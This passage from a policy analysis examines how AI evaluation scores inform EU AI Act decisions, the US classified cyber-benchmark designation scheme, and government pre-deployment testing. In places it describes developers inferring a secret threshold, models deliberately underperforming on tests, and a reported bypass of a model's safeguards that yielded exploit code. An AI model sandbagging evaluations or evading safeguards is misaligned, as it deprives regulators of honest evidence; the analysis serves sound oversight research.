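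Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable and to state the conditions under which that justification would fail. Measure 7.3 also requires all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how the testers obtained and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime.

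The provider does not need the Commission to approve the report before releasing the model. An FDA reviewer can keep a drug off the market if the measurements behind the application are poor, but under the code the AI Office might not see the measurements until the model is already in use.

### Relief for models that resemble an earlier one

A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions when compared with a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, the reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Appendix 2.2 sets the conditions for the new model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. It must know of no difference in design or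 safeguards that would materially raise the risk. And the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.

The company then needs no external evaluators for that risk. If the model meets the conditions for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly model report updates that the code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

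No other part of the code ties a consequence so directly to benchmark scores, yet the code does not name the benchmarks or define "negligible". Both matter a good deal. Suppose the company uses five benchmarks of 400 questions each, and that both models would answer 70% correctly in the long run. On each benchmark, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.032,$$

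or 3.2 percentage points, if the errors are independent. With no tolerance at all, the new model has roughly an even chance of passing each benchmark, so it would pass all five only about one time in thirty, although it is no more capable than the old one. With a tolerance of 5 points it would pass about 73% of the time. But a model that was really 3 points better on every benchmark would then also pass, about one time in five.

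More questions would make the comparison more reliable. With 4,000 per benchmark and a tolerance of 2 points, the equally capable model would pass about 88% of the time and the better one almost never. A tolerance makes the test more lenient, but the code also tells companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which would make it stricter. A qualified benchmark could settle this by specifying the number of questions, the number of runs and the permitted difference. Somebody would still have to show that a model with no higher score is no more dangerous.

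Commitment 6, on protecting models against theft, makes a similar comparison. It exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The code does not specify a test for this either. A general-capability score of the kind proposed for classification might work as one.

### What the code is worth in law

Following the code helps a provider show that it complies with Article 55 but, according to the code, is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has also promised to place more trust in companies that sign, while others, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

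A harmonised standard carries more weight. It is a technical specification that one of the European standards organisations writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet the standard have a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains that this puts the burden on public authorities to prove that a product does not comply. *Article 40*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, extends the presumption to general-purpose models, as far as the standard covers their obligations.

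In EU law, this is probably the closest match to qualification by the FDA, since any provider could use the standard without having to prove again that it is suitable. But the presumption would cover only what the standard covers. A standard for testing biological capabilities could establish that a provider had evaluated its model properly, but not that it had reduced the risk enough. If a provider tested its model properly, got an alarming result and released the model anyway, the standard would protect it only against claims that its testing was inadequate.

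Standards also take a long time. The European committee responsible for AI standards dates from June 2021, and the Commission's FAQ gives 2026 as the expected date for the first harmonised standards, which cover high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 41*, the Commission can, under certain conditions, adopt "common specifications" without waiting for a standards body to finish its work. These create the same presumption for general-purpose models. The FAQ describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards", which is right as a contrast with codes of practice but leaves out common specifications.

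### The Commission's own decision

The provider first decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can then decide whether to test the model itself and demand changes. Since August it has been able to enforce both with fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The office can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the documents and information the Commission has requested are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. A worrying test score could be a reason for the second kind of evaluation. For the first, a missing or badly documented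 score might matter more than a high one, because that kind depends on gaps in the evidence.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can request a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its source code, and the same access as the provider's employees. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not cover which tests to run or how good they must be.

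If the Commission finds a problem, it can use *Article 93*. The European Commission's text of the article lists three kinds of measure, and a test result has a different role in each.

| What the Commission may request | What Article 93 requires first |
|---|---|
| (a) Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern such things as documentation | No evaluation |
| (b) Measures to mitigate a risk | An Article 92 evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
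| (c) Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | No evaluation, only that the request is "necessary and appropriate", as for (a) and (b) |

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, so the Commission apparently cannot use it to make a company improve poor safety testing, although it could pursue a fine. An evaluation matters most under point (b), because the Commission needs one before it can ask for mitigation. The text sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is much harsher. In practice, the Commission would have trouble defending a recall as necessary without good evidence about the model.

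The Commission can also take urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The implementing regulation allows this if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has broken the Act. A quick test might help to establish the risk, but it would be less useful for proving the breach, because a dangerous capability is not in itself an infringement.

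Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026 as the date on which the Commission made its first formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman responded to incidents involving OpenAI's agents in September by pointing out that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases.

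The Commission has few people for this work, which gives it more reason to want qualified tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Christoph adds that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to test frontier models, and cites a recommendation to expand the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030.

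### Choosing the testers and choosing the test

So far, the AI Office's work on evaluation quality has mostly concerned the people who carry out evaluations. It held a workshop in July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October, gives the aim as creating a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test models, and be free of the provider's financial, managerial and operational influence.

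A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a provider over an extended period and have employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether there should be public qualification tiers for these evaluators, and whether the AI Office or someone else should grade them. It also asks what evaluators should have access to, what they should be free to publish, and how a provider could redact or delay their findings. Another suggested question, about which risks suit embedded evaluation, is more about methods.

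This work is useful, but it covers who runs the tests and doesn't establish which tests are valid. Two excellent, fully independent teams could still disagree about whether a model had reached a tier. The code's list of indicative credentials has the same limit. It includes a relevant doctorate, three years' experience, and having designed a widely used evaluation method, but someone with all of these can still choose a test that measures the wrong thing. Embedded evaluators could help validate tests, though, since they may be able to compare a model's scores with what it does inside the company.

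### Whose definitions the AI Office enforces

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing the Act using definitions it has little power over. Providers still decide much of what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. The article describes the code as creating a presumption of compliance. The Act does not go that far, but the article's main argument does not depend on this point. Measure 4.1 does let providers write their own tiers, so two companies' tiers may be hard to compare.

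One example is OpenAI's testing of its model GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a task, which left unclear whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible but objects that OpenAI did not have to present it as a value judgement. The way refusals are counted can change a score considerably. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 40, it scores 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. Only the last method would put the model in a tier that starts at 60%.

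Martino Lena doubts that the regulator could solve this by setting fixed definitions, because fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal when the technology changes so fast. Lena instead proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements. Providers would have to disclose what they decided at each point, so that outsiders could compare their decisions.

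The objection about speed is serious, but it applies more to permanent tests than to tests with an expiry date. Under the code, companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and Measure 7.6 lists better evaluation methods among the reasons for an earlier update. A qualified test could be reviewed on the same cycle. It would settle how to treat refusals for one purpose and one version, and companies could still report other scores alongside it. The proposed list of judgements would be more useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the test would not settle.

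### Two contexts of use, and the six conditions

For the provider's decision, a context-of-use statement for a biology test might read:

A provider may rely on scores from a named set of virology tasks to judge, under Measure 4.1 of the code, whether a general-purpose AI model has reached a stated biological risk tier. The provider or an external evaluator runs the current version of the tasks on the model with the fewest safeguards, using stated tools, a stated number of attempts and a stated rule for handling refusals. A score at least a stated margin below the tier boundary supports a finding that the model has not reached the tier. The score does not show that safeguards work or that the overall risk is acceptable.

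The Commission could use the same tasks, but would need a different statement:

> The Commission may rely on scores from this set of tasks when deciding whether to request mitigation measures under Article 93(1)(b). The AI Office or its appointed experts run the tasks during an Article 92 evaluation, under the same stated conditions. A score that exceeds the tier boundary by a stated margin supports a finding that the model has the capability. The Commission must also consider the model's safeguards and availability. A score reported by the provider may support a decision to open an evaluation, but not a request for measures.

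The margins lie on opposite sides of the boundary because each body needs to avoid a different mistake. If the provider wrongly concludes that a model has not reached the tier, it may release something dangerous with too little protection. If the Commission wrongly concludes that a model has reached it, it may impose costly measures without good grounds and lose in court. Suppose the boundary is a score of 50% and the test's standard error is 3 points. To keep the chance of each mistake to about one in twenty for a model at the boundary, the provider would need a score of 45% or less, and the Commission one of 55% or more. A score between those figures would justify neither conclusion, and both bodies would need other evidence.

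| Condition | Provider's decision | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | The provider, though the AI Office reviews its reasons | The Commission |
| Consequence | Release, restriction, delay or more safeguards | An evaluation or mitigation measures |
| Result on which the decision turns | Partly | Yes for mitigation, less so for opening an evaluation |
| Repeated use | Frequent | Uncertain |
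| Reference standard | Possible for biology and cyber, weak for the other two risks | The same, with a greater need to persuade a court |
| Revision | Easy under the code, slow under a harmonised standard | Fairly easy |

For a provider, the first condition requires assurance that the AI Office will not reject its test when it reads the model report. Under the code, the AI Office could say publicly that it regards a test as adequate, but a legal presumption would require a harmonised standard or a common specification.

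How much an evaluation result determines the provider's decision depends on the risk tiers, which the provider can change. A provider that disliked a result could move a tier boundary, though it would have to explain the change and send the AI Office the new framework within five business days. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation, but the Act does not prescribe any particular test.

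Providers would use the test for each new model and many updates, so the cost of qualifying it could be spread over many uses. Signatories of the code already recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods. The Commission's own evaluations may be rare, so qualifying a test for them alone would make little sense.

For biological risk, researchers could validate the tasks against human uplift studies, checking whether models that score higher also help novices more in the laboratory. Such studies are slow, and each covers only a few models. On cyber tasks, researchers could compare models with skilled professionals. For manipulation and loss of control, where Vanschoren found testing still at an early stage, it is much less clear what a good score should predict.

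The Commission could replace the tasks used in its own evaluations without new legislation, as long as it told providers which version applied. Under the code, a provider could also switch to a new version at its next report. A harmonised standard would be harder to revise if it included the tasks, so it might be better for the standard to specify how to build, run and validate the test, with the current tasks kept in a separate list.

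## Designating a "covered frontier model" under US Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump issued on 2 June 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it scores high enough on a government test of its cyber capabilities. Both the test and the cut-off are secret. The score is meant to decide the designation by itself, whereas in the EU the Commission or a provider has to weigh a capability score alongside other factors.

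Trump had rejected a stricter version less than two weeks before signing the order. The Next Web reports that the draft he turned down on 21 May included a mandatory 90-day review before release. The review in the signed order is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave three agencies 60 days to build the scheme: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones.

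The agencies' first task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

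It isn't clear whether "such a determination" means choosing the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean the power to decide whether an individual model meets a threshold that the agencies set together. On their reading, the person who applies the threshold does not set it alone, which would be a modest safeguard.

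The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

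The government therefore gets a head start over the trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer just a week. The 30 days apply to models that are already covered, but someone must first test a model to find out whether it is covered, and the order sets no time limit for that stage.

Section 2 also uses the label. It directs CISA to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better security tools. These can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so designation marks a model as potentially useful to defenders as well as dangerous in attackers' hands.

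Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Formally, a developer can release its model without going through the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### A score that produces a label

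Section 3 supplies most of what a context of use needs to connect a measurement to a decision. It specifies a capability (advanced cyber skills), a subject (AI models), a decision (designation) and someone to make it. It also requires a cut-off, which even the FDA's proposed pathology dataset did not have. The designation does not depend on the number of users or the size of the model. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *New AI Executive Order* that the test could signal a move away from the compute thresholds the federal government previously relied on.

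The director probably keeps some discretion, because the order describes the threshold as the level at which a model "should", not "must", get the label. But the order gives no other criterion. If the director designated a model that scored well below the threshold, or did not designate one that scored well above it, the purpose of the test would be unclear.

The scheme's narrow scope has drawn criticism. Theo Bearman, one of the researchers whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, wants designations to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up research and development on its own. These concerns are reasonable, but a narrow scope helps with qualification because a single score that mixed hacking with virology would be harder to interpret and much harder to validate. Adding a separate test and threshold for each danger would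 be better.

O'Brien identifies a different gap, which concerns models used internally. Companies often use their most capable models this way for a long time before release, and may never release some of them. A developer can ask about any model "under development", but the 30-day access period counts back from a planned release date, which a model has only if its developer intends to release it.

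### What the scheme lacks

Nobody outside the process knows what the test measures. "Advanced cyber capabilities" could mean finding unknown software flaws, writing code that exploits them, or breaking into a company's network and moving through it unnoticed. A model can be excellent at the first and poor at the last. Without a public statement of which skills count, a hospital or a foreign government can learn little about what a model can do from its "covered" designation.

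There is also no published evidence that the test works. The NSA has published nothing like the FDA's public reviews. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it without outside validation, and proposes bringing in outside assessors.

Developers cannot run the NSA's benchmark on their own models. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can with a federal standard. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, European or British testers might be unable to compare their own results with the NSA's on the same unreleased model.

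Finally, a developer cannot appeal a designation. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. In the EU, by contrast, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. Because the US scheme is voluntary, a developer that thinks the label is wrong can withdraw, but that makes an appeal unnecessary only if withdrawing has no negative consequences for the developer.

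### How voluntary the scheme is

Events in June suggest that refusing the government could have serious consequences for a developer. According to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to its most advanced models within 90 minutes. It lifted the controls on 30 June. In between, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners, which it said the government had requested. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI released the model broadly only after the government agreed. The think tank argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

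All of this happened before the framework was finished, so it does not show that a benchmark score decided anything. The Commerce Department also acted under its export powers, which do not depend on the order. But the events of June give developers good reason to cooperate even when they disagree with a designation. The NSA itself may add to this pressure. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the agency's efforts during a dispute over encryption as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

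Ropes & Gray expects a milder version of this, in which voluntary rules become the standard of care once most large companies follow them. Either way, it would be unwise to validate the benchmark as if a wrong designation were harmless.

### The withheld framework

The agencies apparently met their 1 August deadline, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with selected companies.

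Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Protect Democracy, the non-profit organisation where El-Mallawany works, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups sent the president a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that month. The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little.

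On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index of 30 records. One record is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly under the national security exemption. That exemption protects only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August reports that the framework was not classified. The framework may have been classified later or only in part, or the exemption may not apply. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

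The index also lists 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". These records are the best available evidence about designations. They show that the government has treated at least one model as covered, but it has not named any. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

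The earliest of these records is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited preview. It may concern GPT-5.6, though the index does not confirm this. If officials were already treating that model as covered, they may not yet have had a finished threshold. But the wording of the index dates from October, and whoever wrote it may have applied the new term to older emails.

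### The case for secrecy, and its limits

The case for keeping the tasks secret is strong. A developer that had them could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then be a poor measure of the model's ability to attack anything else. Publishing the tasks could also help attackers directly, because they might contain unfixed software flaws or reveal how the NSA breaks into systems.

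It is weaker for the threshold. A developer that knew the exact figure might train a model to perform just below it during testing, and a rival government would learn what level of skill worries the United States. But secrecy gives only partial protection, because each designation reveals something. Suppose a developer has its own cyber test that ranks models in the same order as the NSA's, and knows that the threshold lies somewhere between 40% and 80% on its own scale. If it submits a model scoring 60%, the answer halves the range. Three well-placed submissions would reduce it from 40 points to

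$$\frac{40}{2^3} = 5.$$

Real models' scores will not fall so conveniently, and no two tests rank every model the same way. Still, a company that submits many models will gradually learn roughly where the threshold is, which a newcomer won't know.

The case for secrecy looks weakest for the framework. Publishing its rules on how long the government keeps access, who may see the model and how a company's secrets stay protected would not help anybody cheat on the test or attack a network. The coalition letter says that some portions may need to remain confidential, but that the government must disclose the standards, structure and operational details. That may go too far if "standards" includes the exact threshold, but otherwise publication seems unlikely to do harm.

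Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The selected companies could plan their releases around the rules and ask for changes before they were final. There is no sign that these companies saw the test tasks, so their advantage comes from early access to the rules. It could grow if the NSA tells them their scores, which the order permits.

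This may hardly matter to a small developer whose models are far below the frontier. It matters more to a company that publishes its model weights, because a staged release to trusted partners is awkward for it. Such a company would want to know well in advance whether its next model is likely to be covered.

### Secret tasks with a public validation record

A qualified test can keep its contents secret while the evidence for it is public, as with the FDA's heart-rhythm database.

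A public record of the NSA's benchmark could list the kinds of skill tested, the approximate number of tasks for each, and the tools and time allowed. It could also include how experienced security professionals did on the same tasks, how much a model's score varies between runs, and how often a repeat run moves a model near the threshold to the other side of it. None of this would reveal a task. The NSA could also publish a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the benchmark's files that would change if the files were altered. Reviewers with security clearance could then confirm that the version in use matched the public record.

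Some people want much more openness. In an essay cited by El-Mallawany, Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce Department's testing centre, argues that the government should establish public, standardised testing tools and that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs the risk of disclosure. That seems right for methods and validation results, but probably not for tasks built on live software flaws.

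A compromise would be to qualify a public companion to the NSA's own test. The NSA would run both tests on a range of models and publish how closely the scores agree. A developer could then rely on a low public score as evidence that its model was well below the threshold. Training on the public tasks would do limited damage, since it would raise scores and send more models to the NSA for testing. The greater risk is that developers would deliberately make their models underperform, so someone would have to spot-check low scores. Publishing the comparison would also reveal roughly where the threshold lies, but frequent participants can work that out anyway.

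### A context of use, and the six conditions

A public context-of-use statement for the classified test might read:

The director of the National Security Agency may rely on scores from the current version of a classified set of cyber tasks when determining whether an AI model is a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409. The tasks measure the model's ability to find unknown software flaws, exploit them, and move through a defended network without human help. Government testers run them on the model with its safeguards off, using a specified set of tools, amount of time and number of attempts. A score at or above the classified threshold supports designation. The score does not show whether the model is safe to release and provides no evidence about other dangers.

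The skills in the second sentence and the instruction about safeguards are guesses at what a sensible statement would contain, because the order doesn't specify either.

The scheme does best on the third condition, that the decision depends on the result. It also has a named decision-maker, the NSA's director. FDA reviewers may not honour a qualification, but that problem is very unlikely here because the director would be relying on a benchmark that the NSA helped to build. The drawback is that nobody independent can reject a bad test.

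The formal consequences of a wrong designation decision are small. A developer whose model is wrongly designated may give the government up to 30 days' access and expose some trade secrets, while a missed model reaches its first outside users without the government having had earlier access. A moderate error rate would be acceptable if these were the only consequences. If designation can in practice delay a public release, the evidence needs to be considerably better.

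*Repeated use* is likely at first, since several developers release new models every year. But the threshold is a level of skill, and models keep improving. If the threshold stays fixed, every new frontier model will soon meet it, and the test will no longer distinguish between them.

Cyber capabilities have a better *reference standard* than most other dangerous capabilities, because testers can check whether a model broke into a system and compare its performance with that of professionals on the same task. The NSA may know more than anyone else about which skills matter in real attacks. It could probably validate the test well, and may already have done so, but it has published nothing that would let outsiders tell whether it has.

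*Revision* is almost too easy, because the agencies have to "maintain" the benchmark and can change the tasks or the threshold without telling the public. That lets them keep up with new models, but a model designated in September may not have met the same standard as one designated in June. Each designation should at least state the version of the benchmark used. A later president could also end the scheme by revoking the order, as President Trump did on 20 January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI.

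## Pre-deployment testing by government institutes in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were testing unreleased frontier models well before the NSA had a classified benchmark. Neither institute can approve a model or stop its release. CAISI is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

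### What the agreements provide

Developers give the institutes access through voluntary agreements. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, a developer that signs a memorandum of understanding gives CAISI access to models before and after release, and waives its terms of service so that CAISI staff may try to break the safeguards. The two sides share results in confidence.

On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

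The slides divide CAISI's tests into several groups. Automated tests cover general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics. National security tests cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Another group tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools.

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests safeguards as well as capabilities. CEPA, a think tank, lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Microsoft signed with both the US and British institutes, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives at least as much space to developing better test methods as to testing Microsoft's own models.

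The developer gets the findings in confidence and decides what to do with them. NIST says the intended effect is "voluntary product improvements". None of these public descriptions mentions a pass mark or a promise by the developer to act on a bad result.

### Two published evaluations

The centre's recent published results cover Chinese models, most of which anyone can download. These results are the best public evidence of how the institutes work, though the tests were not strictly pre-deployment.

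In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company had put it online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Once the weights were published, nobody would be able to withdraw them. The institutes published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. A model gets credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the best models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

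The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. They also noted that the simulation is easier than attacking a real network because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers deliberately included.

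That single success is a weak basis for a decision. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so a rule based on whether a model can finish the attack would miss it about one time in three. The average number of steps varies less, but it is harder to relate to a level of danger.

The test is also becoming outdated quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that in April a preview of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step attack, in three attempts out of ten. By late July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had finished what appears to be the same attack. A threshold based on finishing it would have applied to one model in April and half a dozen by late July.

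CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, covered much more ground. In April it ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method from school testing, item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}},$$

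where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the scores, giving each field equal weight, and converted capability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model at 800 points, plus or minus 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek's model multiplies the odds of solving a task by $10^{460/400} \approx 14$, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

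DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. The difference seems to come mainly from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions that also appears in the EU classification proposal, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which is a good reason to trust its estimate more. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly.

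Even so, the set-up affected some scores. CAISI notes that its scores on one public programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. It also estimated the model's cyber score from only a subset of the tasks.

Neither evaluation specifies a decision it was meant to inform. The Kimi K3 results would have been most useful to Moonshot, which was about to publish the model's weights, but nothing indicates that the company asked for the results.

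### Whether findings change a release

The record is fullest for Anthropic's models. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took both offline.

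Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government then lifted the controls.

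Amazon's finding led to a change in a safeguard. CAISI's documented contribution was to check the fix, and only the developer's summary of CAISI's findings is public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but to have had little influence on the decision.

The episode does make a good case for a qualified test. Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including much weaker ones, and every one of them could produce it. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though, and there was no accepted test that could have settled the matter for both sides. It has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four criteria:

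- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily other people could find it.

The first criterion is the most promising for qualification, because testers can run the same tasks on older models and compare.

The timing suggests that testing mattered more for GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light for the broad launch in July (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". No published test result explains the delay or why it ended.

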